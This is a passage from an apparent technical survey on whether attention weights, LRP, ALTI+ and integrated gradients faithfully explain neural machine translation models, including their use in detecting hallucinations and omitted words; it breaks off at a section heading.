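Large weights can mislead in the opposite direction, particularly in attention flow. Suppose the decoder gives the end-of-sentence token a weight of 0.8, and the encoder's attention connects that token's position to "not" with a capacity of 0.5. The computed flow from "not" to the decoder by this route can then be as high as 0.5, even if the token's value vector is so close to zero that hardly any information gets through. This could be one reason why Tang and colleagues found high flow to both dropped and translated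 negation cues, though they did not report the value vector lengths needed to check this.

Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector would correct this error. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found that vectors also tend to be shorter for common words, while attention weights are almost unrelated to word frequency. If the same is true of translation models, raw weights would overstate the contribution of common words such as "not", even when the model attends to the right word.

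## Do attention weights reflect what the model uses? Three experiments

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights mostly don't explain a model's predictions. In one of their examples, a recurrent network attended to "waste" when it judged a film review negative, but weights that put the attention on "was" gave the same prediction. Across their tasks, attention also correlated only weakly with gradients and erasure. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the learned weights can be informative even when other weights give the same prediction. A model that reduces a 179-word review to a yes-or-no answer can reach that answer in many ways, and attention offers one possible explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the recurrent network's weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On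 film reviews, the simpler network scored 0.905 (out of 1) with these weights, 0.888 when it learned its own and 0.863 with equal weights, so the recurrent network's weights contained information about which words matter.

Neither study tested translation. A translation model chooses from tens of thousands of words rather than two labels, so it is less likely to give the same answer by chance.

### Contradictory attention weights

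Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, ran a similar test on a recurrent German–English model. At each step, they changed the attention weights so that the most attended source word no longer had the most weight, and checked whether the model still chose the same target word. They tested each step separately, so a change at one step couldn't affect the rest of the translation.

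The German source sentence "und wir wollen dieses material für alle verfügbar machen" means "and we want to make this material accessible to everyone". The model attended mostly to "verfügbar" when it wrote "accessible". It still wrote "accessible" after the researchers removed all attention from "verfügbar" and gave most of it to "alle" (everyone).

The two explanations for this prediction may not contradict each other. "alle" stands right before "verfügbar", so the encoder's vector at "alle" probably also contains information about "verfügbar", and the model may have used the same German word both times. If so, the example doesn't show that the model could do without "verfügbar".

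Moradi and colleagues tried three kinds of contradictory weights on the whole test set, along with some other changes for comparison. The figures are the percentages of target words that stayed the same. Function words here include punctuation and the end-of-sentence token, as well as words like "the" and "is".

| Change to the weights | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled at random | 33 | 6 |
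| All made equal | 53 | 11 |
| Largest weight removed | 52 | 15 |
| Same word under at least one of these | 68 | 21 |
| Only the largest weight kept | 71 | 83 |
| All weights set to zero | 9 | 0 |

About two thirds of the output is function words, so contradictory weights exist for roughly 53 percent of all tokens. The true share must be higher, because other changes might have preserved more words.

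The researchers conclude that attention weights are unreliable as explanations, but their results support this better for function words than for content words. Removing the largest weight changed 85 percent of the content words, and keeping only that weight preserved 83 percent of them, so the most attended position does matter for most content words.

Function words depend more on the target prefix. An extreme case is the "'t" in words like "don't", which is a separate token in this model. It stayed the same 96 percent of the time, since hardly anything else can follow "don". The model introduced the negation one token earlier, so the attention weights at "'t" don't explain why the sentence is negated.

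"Stayed the same" is also a coarse criterion. If the probability of "accessible" fell from 0.9 to 0.4 and no other word exceeded 0.4, the output would still count as the same, even though attention had made a large difference.

In the last row of the table, where the decoder had no attention at all, the only words that survived were commas. The 9 percent of function words that survived is about 8,500 tokens, and the translations contain 8,582 commas, so nearly every comma survived. The decoder, which had never received an empty source vector in training, may have written a comma at almost every step. That is more likely than the suggestion by Moradi and colleagues that the decoder is very good at predicting commas, because other highly predictable words did not survive.

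This illustrates an objection that Wiegreffe and Pinter had raised against Jain and Wallace. The model's attention was trained together with the rest of the model, so replacing the weights by hand puts the model in a state it would never reach by itself. If the predicted word changes, that unfamiliar state may be the only cause. An unchanged word is stronger evidence, so the test is better at showing that a prediction does not depend on particular weights than at showing that it does.

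### Training a model to depend on its attention

In their next study, *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar tried to strengthen this dependence. They define faithfulness as the share of output words that change under all three kinds of contradictory weights. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) describes a similar ideal, in which small changes to the weights don't change a prediction but larger ones do.

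Their German–English model began with a faithfulness of 76 percent for content words and 32 percent for function words. They then trained it further with a penalty that grows with the probability the model still gives its original word under contradictory weights. Faithfulness rose to 89 percent for content words and 86 percent for function words. Translation quality improved slightly, by 0.4 BLEU for German–English and 0.7 for Czech–English, compared with models given the same amount of extra training without the penalty.

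In one example, the source sentence describes something as hundreds of kilometres away "im norden" (in the north). The original model translated this as "hundreds of miles away from north america", and changing its attention did not alter that phrase. The retrained model left out "america". Presumably the original model had added the word because it often follows "north".

The penalty uses the same three manipulations as the test, so some of the improvement may be specific to them. But the improvement does carry over from one manipulation to another. A Czech–English model trained only against shuffled weights also became far more sensitive to equal weights, and its score for function words rose from 48 to 97 percent.

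The more basic limitation is that the training changes the model, so attention explains the new model better but we learn nothing further about the original. More dependence also isn't always better, since a model can correctly write "gentlemen" because it has just written "ladies and".

The study also tested whether sharply focused attention is more faithful. A penalty on spread-out weights halved their entropy, a measure of spread, but faithfulness stayed at 76 percent for content words and 33 percent for function words. Sharper attention plots are therefore no more trustworthy.

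### Cross-attention and saliency in speech models

Another way to test attention is to compare it, unaltered, with a method that takes more compute. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that transcribe English and Italian speech (speech recognition) or translate it into text in the other language (speech translation). These models have a Transformer decoder with ordinary cross-attention, but their encoder reads audio.

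For comparison, they used SPES, a form of erasure for speech. It masks random patches of the spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy by time and frequency, and records how much the probabilities of each output token change. It repeats this 20,000 times. For the smallest model, this took about 27 hours on a test set with three hours of English speech, while producing the transcripts took two and a half minutes. The model already computes attention weights as it transcribes, so they would be a convenient substitute if they matched the SPES results.

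Papi and colleagues also made a second kind of saliency map, for which they set random output vectors of the encoder to zero instead of masking the audio. These are the correlations with cross-attention for their largest model, averaged over all heads and layers:

| Task | Saliency of the audio | Saliency of the encoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| English recognition | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| English–Italian translation | 0.55 | 0.68 |
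| Italian recognition | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Italian–English translation | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Across all the models, the correlations range from 0.49 to 0.63 for the audio and from 0.52 to 0.75 for the encoder's output. The paper restates these as percentages and concludes that cross-attention captures about 50 percent of the relevance of the input and at best 52 to 75 percent of the relevance of the encoder's output. But the share of the variation in one map that a straight-line relationship with the other can account for is the square of the correlation. That share is about 24 to 40 percent for the audio, which is below the paper's 50 percent, and 27 to 57 percent for the encoder's output.

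The two sets of figures differ because a speech model's encoder, too, mixes information between positions. If it moves much of the information about a word to a position half a second later, cross-attention to that position shows where the information is in the encoder's output, but not where the word is in the audio. Comparing attention with the saliency of the encoder's output removes this mismatch, and the correlation rises by 0.03 to 0.18.

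Papi and colleagues attribute the whole rise to this mixing, but some of it may come from compressing the audio map. They had to compress that map to compare it with cross-attention, which has no frequency axis. On their development data, the choice between averages and maximum values for this compression changed the correlation from 0.46 to 0.57. The map of the encoder's output doesn't need to be compressed this way.

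Even the second set of correlations is well below 1, and mixing in the encoder can't explain why. Attention weights leave out the size of the value vectors, and averaging the weights over layers doesn't account for how the decoder combines those layers. The saliency maps are also estimates with their own errors.

A deletion test suggests that flaws in the saliency maps don't fully explain their disagreement with cross-attention. Papi and colleagues removed the audio in order of importance and scored each ranking by how quickly the transcripts deteriorated, with higher scores being better. Cross-attention scored 41.2, compared with 52.9 for the saliency map compressed to the same resolution. The full map scored 91.3, so most of its advantage over attention comes from its finer detail in time and frequency.

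These results concern where in the source a prediction gets its information. They don't measure how much of the prediction comes from the source, since both saliency maps hold the prefix fixed. The researchers also removed beginning- and end-of-sentence tokens before comparing the maps, so the correlations leave out cases where attention gathers on those tokens.

How well the figures apply to text is also uncertain. A transcript follows the audio in order, so two maps for speech recognition can match on the rough time of each word and on little else. Translation changes the word order more, and for English speech the correlation with the audio was lower for translation than for recognition.

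### Explanations as hints for another model

Nourbakhsh and colleagues asked whether an explanation helps another model produce the right translation. They used two trained translation models as teachers and computed maps with eight explanation methods. Each map gives the importance of every source token for every target token. They then trained new models, the students, on 220,000 sentence pairs per language pair and combined the maps with the students' attention scores, for instance by multiplying the two. They reasoned that a map that captures how source and target depend on each other should improve the student.

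These are BLEU scores for German–English, with maps from the smaller teacher (Marian-MT) multiplied into the scores of either the encoder's self-attention or cross-attention:

| Source of the map | Encoder attention | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 25.6 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 24.7 |
| Gradient × activation | 37.7 | 28.6 |
| Gradient saliency | 33.8 | 26.1 |
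| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 21.8 |

Value zeroing replaces a token's value vector with zeros and measures how much the representations built from it change. Gradient × activation multiplies the encoder's output vectors by their gradients. GradientSHAP averages gradients over many randomly altered inputs.

Maps derived from attention greatly helped the student model when used in encoder attention, with similar results for French and Arabic, but in cross-attention they rarely helped and often made it worse. When attention maps replaced the student's own cross-attention scores for Arabic–English, BLEU fell from 40.7 to 13.7.

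Attention did less well with the larger teacher, mBART. mBART's attention maps gave the last source token the highest value for every target token, and three of the four ways of combining these maps with the student's encoder attention lowered the German–English score. Value zeroing worked best for this teacher, as one would expect if the last source token has a value vector close to zero.

### What the maps give away

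A gain of 20 BLEU is far more than one would expect from better attention alone. The students did so well because the researchers computed the maps from the human translation and supplied them at test time as well. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the setting an oracle and using the scores only to rank the methods.

However, the ranking may reflect how much information about the translation each map contains. Suppose a method encoded the human translation as numbers in the map, without using the teacher at all. A student that learned the code would get a nearly perfect score, even though the map would explain nothing about the teacher. Real maps contain less information, but they do include the length of the translation and the rough order in which it uses the source words. The teacher's attention at each step also depends on the prefix, so it can contain some information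 about the earlier words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with the simpler network is safer in this respect. They also used one model's weights to guide another, but the first model computed them from the review alone, without the correct answer.

The maps helped in the encoder's self-attention, which adds to the suspicion. Self-attention there relates source tokens to other source tokens, so a map from source to target has no natural meaning. The researchers call the result counterintuitive and suggest that the encoder makes information about the future target available to the whole sequence, which would be a leak.

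The failure in cross-attention is also weak evidence about faithfulness. During training, the student is always given the human translation as its prefix, so each column of the map belongs to the right token. At test time, the student generates its own prefix, and if it uses one more word than the human translation, every later column is off by one. This misalignment is Nourbakhsh and colleagues' main hypothesis for the failure. Forced decoding would be a simple way to test it because it keeps the columns aligned.

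In two controls, random maps lowered the German–English score by 2.8 points and nearly diagonal maps lowered it by 4.2, so the choice of map matters. Neither control separates information about the teacher from information about the translation. Word links from a statistical aligner would be a better control, because an aligner uses both sentences but has no access to the teacher. If its links helped as much as attention did, the gains would be weak evidence of how the teacher works.

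In another version, the student had to reproduce the teacher's own translation, which comes closer to testing faithfulness. Attention maps raised the German–English score from 54.6 to 75.4, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed. But the maps now came from the teacher's translation, so they could reveal the text the student had to produce.

Attention may also have an advantage unrelated to faithfulness. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a separate Transformer to predict each method's maps from the source and target. The better it recovered the three most important source tokens for each target token, the more the maps had helped the student, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97 across the eight methods. Attention maps were the easiest to predict, as expected, since Transformers already compute attention.

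The experiment measures how useful a map is for reconstructing a given translation. An explanation can be useful without being faithful, like Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system that highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong. A faithful map of a complicated process might score badly because it is hard for a Transformer to reproduce. A map can also be easy to reproduce for a trivial reason, as mBART's is because it always peaks on the last token.

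### Words that the models did not write

None of these researchers designed their experiments to test omissions. Moradi and colleagues changed the attention for words that the model had produced, and Papi and colleagues made a saliency map for each output token, so a dropped word doesn't appear in either analysis. The human translations that Nourbakhsh and colleagues used do contain words a model might drop, but the maps then have columns for those words, giving the student a cue that something belongs there. Even if the student translates them correctly, that doesn't explain why another model would leave them out.

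A result on the end-of-sentence token is the closest this work comes to studying omissions. A model that chooses this token too early drops the rest of the source, as in the 2017 example where the translation stopped at "senate" and lost "and house". In the 2019 study, 94 percent of the end-of-sentence tokens stayed the same under at least one kind of contradictory weights. Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention shouldn't be used to debug translations that end too early. They suggest that the decision to stop comes from hidden units that track the translation's length. An earlier study had reported such units, but Moradi and colleagues didn't examine them.

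The 94 percent covers all 6,748 endings in the test set, most of which were presumably in the right place. Once a translation is complete and has its full stop, ending it is the obvious next step whatever the attention weights are. Ending too early is a less obvious choice because the source still contains untranslated words, and attention to those words might change the outcome. Testing this would require collecting translations that stopped too early, moving the attention at the last step to the untranslated words, and checking whether the model continues.

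## Measuring how much of each prediction comes from the source

The saliency maps of Papi and colleagues show where in the source a prediction gets its information, but not how much of the prediction comes from the source (the source contribution). The source contribution matters because a model that relies too heavily on the target prefix may write fluent text with little connection to the source. Neither cross-attention nor plain rollout can measure it, but ALTI+ and a version of relevance propagation for the Transformer are designed to.

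### Keeping the total constant

In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov start from the logit of the model's top-ranked token, the token's raw score before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. They pass this score backwards through the network so that the total stays the same at every stage, a property called conservation. Gradients and erasure can rank words by importance, but their scores don't add up to the prediction, so we can't read them as shares of it.

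The basic LRP rule isn't suitable for shares either, because its scores can be negative or far larger than the total. Voita and colleagues use the αβ-rule, which treats inputs that raise a neuron's value separately from inputs that lower it. Let zᵢ be what input i adds to the neuron, with zᵢ⁺ its positive part and zᵢ⁻ its negative part. Then

share of i = α · zᵢ⁺ / Σₖ zₖ⁺ + β · zᵢ⁻ / Σₖ zₖ⁻, with α + β = 1

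They set α to 1 and β to 0, which ignores the negative contributions and keeps each input's share of the relevance between 0 and 100 percent. For example, if three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2, their shares are 75, 25 and 0 percent.

Voita and colleagues chose these values after looking at heatmaps. They report that α = β = ½ did not give reasonable patterns, which makes sense, because in the example it would give the inputs 37.5, 12.5 and 50 percent, with the most credit going to the input that lowers the neuron's value. But judging whether a heatmap looks reasonable tests plausibility, and the paper doesn't check the shares against erasure.

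Setting β = 0 can also hide source evidence against a wrong translation. Suppose a model drops a negation even though the source word "not" lowered the score of the positive wording it produced. With β = 0, "not" gets no relevance wherever it acts by lowering a neuron's value.

Some operations, such as the softmax and layer normalisation, are not simple sums. For these, the method uses derivatives to approximate the operation by a linear function. This leaves a constant term that belongs to no particular input, and the method divides that term equally among the inputs.

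### From the decoder into the encoder

LRP works backward through a model layer by layer. In an encoder-decoder model, every decoder layer takes in the encoder's output through cross-attention, so some relevance passes to the encoder at each decoder layer. Voita and colleagues first propagate relevance through the whole decoder, collecting what each layer passes to the encoder, and then propagate the collected relevance through the encoder to the source tokens.

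Suppose a decoder has three layers, and each passes the encoder 20 percent of the relevance it receives. Starting from a total of 1, the top layer passes 0.2, the middle layer 0.16 and the bottom layer 0.128. The source gets 0.488 and the prefix gets the remaining 0.512. In a real model, the percentages vary with the sentence and the step.

If R(source) is the sum over all source tokens and R(target) the sum over all tokens in the prefix, then at every step

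R(source) + R(target) = 1

At the first step there is no prefix yet, so the source contribution is 1 by definition.

The method divides only the chosen token's score, which does not explain why the model chose that token over the others. The choice depends on how the token's logit differs from the other logits, since adding 5 to every logit would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The source contribution covers only the chosen token's logit.

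### How the source contribution changes

Voita and colleagues trained Transformers of the original size on English–French data. They averaged their main results over 1,000 sentence pairs, each with 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens, because steps can only be compared between sentences of the same length. Sentences of 16, 25 and 29 tokens gave the same patterns.

The source contribution falls as the translation proceeds, as expected, because a longer prefix narrows down what can come next and places more demands on fluency. The contribution drops sharply at the end-of-sentence token, where the relevance the source receives is spread over many words.

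The source contributes more when the prefix is the model's own translation than when it is a human translation. The researchers suggest this is because the model's translations are simpler, with fewer rare words and less reordering. Forced decoding may therefore make a model look less dependent on the source than it is in normal use.

They also gave the model random prefixes, which were fluent French translations of other source sentences. Even a single random token lowered the source contribution at all later positions. The remaining source relevance was also less focused on particular words. They interpret this as the model switching to continuing the prefix and ignoring the source.

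This tendency may come from how translation models learn. During training, the prefix is always a correct human translation, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias. Voita and colleagues compared ordinary training with two remedies. Minimum risk training has the model produce whole translations and penalises it according to how far they are from the human translation. Word dropout replaces 10 percent of the tokens on one side of the training pairs with random ones.

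With random prefixes, the model from minimum risk training had the highest source contribution. Dropout on the target side raised the source contribution, and dropout on the source side lowered it. These dropout results are the paper's best evidence that the method is valid, because corrupting one side in training should make a model rely on that side less, and the measured contributions changed as expected in both cases.

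Models trained on more data also generally relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer words, in a comparison of training sets from 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs. During training, the source contribution fell, then rose, then changed direction again as the model slowly converged.

The end-of-sentence token contributed more to the translations than any other source position, which is hard to reconcile with Ferrando and Costa-jussà's earlier finding that its value vectors in cross-attention have almost zero length. Differences in the models and language pairs may fully explain this. But LRP also traces relevance back through the encoder, where the end-of-sentence token can influence the vectors of other words, so it could contribute a lot without the decoder taking anything from its own position.

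All these results show that a model trained on more data relies more on the source on average, but they don't show whether a source contribution of 0.4 at a particular step indicates a problem. Since the contribution varies with the position in the sentence, a useful threshold would have to vary with position too.

Tourni and Wijaya (2023), in *Relevance-guided Neural Machine Translation*, tried to use these relevance scores to improve a model. During training, they multiplied each token's internal vectors by the token's relevance, so that important tokens counted for more. They then used the resulting prediction error either in place of the usual one or added to it. For English–French, this lowered BLEU in every setting. With 132,000 Kazakh–English sentence pairs, the best version scored 8.5, compared with 8.0 for ordinary training, but for Gujarati–English the method lowered an already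 very poor score. Giving more weight to tokens that already have high relevance would not obviously reduce errors, since it also strengthens misplaced relevance.

### Newer propagation rules

Later work found that conservation can fail in attention, which multiplies weights by value vectors that both depend on the input. Suppose a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, and the product, 2, has a relevance of 2. If a rule treats each factor as fixed when scoring the other, both get the full 2, and the total doubles to 4.

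*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the rules of Voita and colleagues break conservation at this point. This could distort the source contribution. If half of a block's relevance goes through the residual connection and half through attention, doubling the attention half changes the split to one third and two thirds. The doubling would affect both self-attention and cross-attention, so it's hard to say whether the source or the prefix gains overall. Achtibat and colleagues did not recompute any source contributions.

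AttnLRP gives each factor half, so weight and value get 1 each. It also changes how relevance passes through two other operations. In layer normalisation, it treats the number that the layer divides by as a constant, because otherwise the constant term of the approximation would absorb about 99 percent of the relevance. In the softmax, it leaves the constant term's share with that term instead of dividing it among the inputs, because a softmax over N inputs outputs 1/N for each even when every input is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs. If AttnLRP were used to measure source contribution, the source and prefix contributions would therefore no longer add up to the whole prediction.

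Achtibat and colleagues also call the older treatment of the softmax unstable. If a rule gives relevance to an input whose value is zero, the next step down must divide by zero. In a test on a language model, relevance scores reached 10¹⁵ in size, compared with at most 4 under AttnLRP. However, their derivation assumes that the next step uses the basic rule. Under the αβ-rule with β = 0, every share lies between 0 and 1, so scores can't explode in this way. They did see instabilities in preliminary experiments with the rules of Voita and colleagues, and left those rules out of the main comparison.

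CP-LRP, a simpler alternative from 2022, treats the attention weights as fixed and passes all the relevance to the values, like Arras's rule for gates. It conserves relevance, but it can't show why the model attended to a word.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods against erasure, masking one token at a time. The table combines its results for BERT with those of Achtibat and colleagues for Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The deletion scores measure how much better the model holds up when it loses the least relevant words first instead of the most relevant. Higher is better in every row, but deletion scores are only comparable within a row.

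| Test | Rollout | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, next word, deletion | −3.49 | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Llama 2, long film reviews, deletion | −0.64 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| BERT, short film reviews, deletion | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| BERT, long film reviews, deletion | 1.47 | 6.75 | 6.36 |
| BERT, short film reviews, correlation with erasure | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| BERT, long film reviews, correlation with erasure | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

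Both LRP methods clearly beat rollout, but neither is consistently better than the other. AttnLRP does much better on Llama 2, while CP-LRP agrees much better with erasure on short reviews. You et al. trace most of that difference to the softmax rule in the middle and later layers.

They also found that AttnLRP can give different explanations for networks that compute the same thing. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying 2 by 3 first, splitting the relevance in half at each multiplication gives the three numbers scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Erasure gives each number a score of 24 either way, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. The relevance scores of two small attention networks without a softmax, which differed only in this grouping, had a correlation of 0.79 instead of 1. A real Transformer has a softmax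 between its two multiplications, so one can't regroup them this way, but the example shows that conservation alone doesn't determine one correct way to divide the relevance.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier methods gave no separate relevance to the vectors or rotations that transformers need to represent each token's position. In models that add position vectors to the token vectors at the input, as the original Transformer does, ignoring the positions' part violates conservation. This is easy to fix when measuring the source's contribution, because a source token's position counts as part of the source. The omission matters more for determining whether the model used a word or only its place in the sentence.

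Researchers have not yet settled on one of the two attention rules. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes DAVE, a 2026 method that also holds the attention weights fixed. *HiLRP* (2026), a method for image models, builds on AttnLRP but uses the CP-LRP rule for attention. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the record of operations that deep-learning software keeps for computing gradients, so researchers don't have to adapt the method to each new model design.

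### ALTI+: comparing vectors with their sum

Ferrando and colleagues work forwards from the input instead of backwards from a score. Each attention block adds up one vector from every position it attends to and one from the residual connection, then normalises the sum. Normalisation divides the sum by a single number, its standard deviation. Once that number is known, one can divide each vector by it separately, so the output o becomes a sum of transformed vectors Tⱼ, plus some bias terms.

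The method then measures how close each of these vectors is to the output. It uses the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two vectors, number by number. If ‖v‖ is the sum of the absolute values in v, the contribution of vector j is

cⱼ = max(0, ‖o‖ − ‖o − Tⱼ‖) / Σₖ max(0, ‖o‖ − ‖o − Tₖ‖)

Suppose a cross-attention block outputs (4, 2), the sum of (3, 1) from the prefix and (1, 1) from a source word. If size and distance are measured by summing absolute values, the output has size 6, the prefix vector is 2 away from it, and the source vector is 4 away. Subtracting each distance from 6 leaves 4 for the prefix and 2 for the source word, so their contributions are 0.67 and 0.33. A vector close to zero, such as that of the end-of-sentence token, is almost 6 away from the output, so it contributes almost nothing however large its attention weight.

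If the two vectors were (5, 2) and (−1, 0) instead, the output would be the same, but the second vector would be at a distance of 7 from it and get a contribution of zero. Like the αβ-rule with β = 0, ALTI+ assigns no contribution to a vector that opposes the output.

In cross-attention, the residual vector stands for everything the decoder already has at that position. ALTI+ divides its share among the prefix positions according to the contributions in the self-attention block just before. Each decoder layer then has a table P of contributions from prefix positions and a table C of contributions from encoder positions, which together add up to one for every step. With E as the product of all the encoder's contribution tables, the source tokens' shares after layer l are

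R_l = P_l R_(l−1) + C_l E, with R₀ = 0

This is the earlier formula for rollout, with measured contributions instead of the fixed value of one-half. If the source contributes 0.3 at every position in the first layer of a two-layer decoder and 0.2 in the second, its total contribution is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. The one-half rule gives 0.75 for any two-layer decoder.

Of that 0.44, the second term (0.24) is source information that the first layer had already added, partly at the positions of earlier target words. A high source contribution may therefore include information that entered as the decoder generated previous words, so it doesn't show that the decoder took information from the source at the current step. The same is true of LRP, where relevance can reach the encoder through any prefix position.

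### How well ALTI+ is supported

Ferrando and colleagues first tested the contributions on the German–English word alignments that Ferrando and Costa-jussà had used. Links based on contributions had an error rate of 38.8, compared with 47.7 for raw attention weights. But masking the final tokens did almost as well (39.3), a difference well within the variation between training runs. Most of the gain over raw attention may therefore come from discounting the end-of-sentence token. The test also covers only one cross-attention block, so it doesn't check the tracing through many layers or the division between source and prefix.

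The link between attention to the end-of-sentence token and a larger residual contribution is more relevant to that division. It was strongest in the last layers and fits the no-op explanation well, but it follows almost from arithmetic alone, because any weight on a near-zero vector leaves less for the others.

The researchers then induced hallucinations by inserting a marker for unknown words into the prefix. They counted a case as a hallucination if the original translation had scored at least 20 BLEU and the new one at most 3. The source contribution fell markedly in these cases, as expected if the model was not using the source.

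However, inserting the marker is an unusual change to the prefix and might lower the source contribution even if the translation remained good. Comparing the hallucinations with translations that remained good after the same insertion would help separate the effect of the marker from that of hallucination. The same problem applies to the random prefixes of Voita and colleagues. Natural hallucinations are a better test of whether a low source contribution goes with a bad translation because they need no inserted marker.

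In M2M, the model for 100 languages, ALTI+ also gave a lower source contribution for translation from English into Zulu and Xhosa than into French and Spanish. Ferrando and colleagues suspect that a prefix in a language with little training data affects the model much as a corrupted one does, but say that this needs more research. The way the model splits words might also explain some of the difference. If it splits Zulu words into more pieces than French ones, more of its tokens are continuations that depend mainly on the previous piece.

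Like rollout, ALTI+ leaves out the feed-forward networks. LRP can include them, although *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early versions of LRP for Transformers left them out too. ALTI+ also stops at the decoder's last vector, before the model scores its vocabulary, so for a given prefix it assigns the same source contribution to every possible next token. If the model gives "can" and "cannot" similar probabilities, ALTI+ can't show which of them the source supports. Voita and colleagues' version of LRP doesn't have this limitation, because it starts from a particular token's score.

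### Translation with decoder-only language models

Large language models now do much of the translation that specialised models used to do, and most have only a decoder. The source is part of the prompt, and the model processes it with the same self-attention it uses for its own output, so there is no cross-attention to inspect. But researchers can still estimate how much each part of the prompt contributes to a prediction.

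Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, used ALTI, the single-stack method from which ALTI+ developed, to measure how much of each prediction comes from the source. They studied Llama 2 and Tower, which is Llama 2 trained further on monolingual and translated text. Both models have 7 billion parameters, and ALTI needed too much memory for larger ones. Each prompt contained five example translations followed by the source sentence. They tested about 1,000 sentences in each direction between English and German and between English and Russian.

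For Tower, the source sentence contributed more than any other part of the prompt at every stage of the translation. The prefix contributed more as the translation got longer, and the source contributed less near the end, as Voita and colleagues had found for encoder-decoder models. The source also contributed more when Tower translated into English than out of it.

Of the five examples, earlier ones contributed more. In models without training on translated text, the first example contributed most in more than 95 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent by chance. Some of this may be an artefact of ALTI, which multiplies matrices across layers as rollout does, because in a masked decoder this favours early positions. But a description of the task placed before the examples contributed very little, so position can't be the only cause.

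Some translations had an unusually low source contribution. In one, Tower copied the translation of the first example instead of translating the source, whose contribution was only about a quarter of that of the first example's source text. Zaranis and colleagues then tested whether low source contributions could detect complete hallucinations in general, using a larger language model to label them:

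| Model | Direction | Hallucinations | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | German–English | 11 | 0.97 |
| Tower | English–Russian | 10 | 0.89 |
| Llama 2 | English–Russian | 23 | 0.52 |

With only 10 hallucinations, one can move the AUC by as much as 0.1. The models still differ greatly, and Zaranis and colleagues offer a reason. Tower's hallucinations were usually copies of an example in the prompt, so they drew on that example instead of the source. Llama 2's hallucinations usually were not copies, and the source contribution detected them no better than guessing. A model can therefore produce text unrelated to the source while ALTI assigns the source an ordinary share.

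### A normal source contribution with a clause missing

Source contribution has a more basic limit for detecting omissions, because both methods score only the tokens that the model wrote. Suppose a model translates a sentence into ten tokens, each with a source contribution of 0.6, and leaves out a clause that would have needed four more. The average is 0.6, which could also be the average for a complete translation, because the ten tokens depend on the source normally and the calculation doesn't measure whether they cover all of it.

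An omission could even raise the average. The source contribution tends to fall as the prefix grows, so a translation that stops early has fewer late tokens with low values. A detector that flags low averages would then rate the incomplete translation as safer than a complete one.

The source contribution at a single step is of limited use for detecting omissions. When a translation ends too early, the error occurs at the end-of-sentence token, but Voita and colleagues found that the source contribution generally drops sharply at this token, so a low value there is normal. When the model skips a word in the middle, the next token it writes may depend strongly on another part of the source, or even on the omitted word, as the relevance scores for "bu" suggested in the 2017 case study.

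The total also doesn't show how much each source word contributed. If the source contributes 0.6 to a token, all of it could come from the verb, or a third of it could come from "not". To find what a translation left out, one has to measure how much each source word contributed to the whole translation.

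## Detecting omitted words with source contributions

Attribution methods give a score to every pair of source and target tokens. The sum of a source word's scores over all the target tokens measures how much the word contributed to the whole translation, so an omitted word should have a low total. Two studies, one using gradients and the other ALTI+, checked these totals against omissions that people had marked.

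### Integrated gradients

He, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, used integrated gradients, a 2017 method that avoids a weakness of plain gradient saliency, namely that gradients are close to zero when the model is very sure of a token. Integrated gradients start from a blank sentence, turn it gradually into the real one, and add up the gradients on the way. The contribution of source word m to target token n is

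IG(m, n) = (xₘ − x′ₘ) · ∫₀¹ ∂Fₙ(x′ + s(x − x′)) / ∂xₘ ds

Here xₘ is the word's vector, x′ₘ is its blank replacement (a vector of zeros), Fₙ is the probability of the target token, and s runs from 0 for the blank sentence to 1 for the real one.

Suppose a source sentence has one word, and the probability of its translation rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over the first half of this path and then stays level. The gradient at the real input is zero, but the integral of the gradient along the path is 0.8. With several source words, their contributions to a token add up to the token's probability given the real source minus its probability given the blank one.

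He and colleagues approximated the integral with 300 steps. They added up each source word's contributions over the whole translation and used a softmax to turn the totals into importance scores that sum to one.

Unlike attention weights, these contributions can be negative. This may help find omissions, because a source phrase missing from the translation can make that translation less likely, an assumption behind Vamvas and Sennrich's deletion test.

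He and colleagues first masked the source words ranked most important and measured how much translation quality fell. Masking five words chosen by integrated gradients lowered Chinese–English quality by over 4 BLEU more than masking five random words, and by about 1 BLEU more than masking the five with the most attention. This supports the method's ranking of the most important words, but doesn't test its ranking of the least important, where omitted words should appear.

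### 553 omitted words

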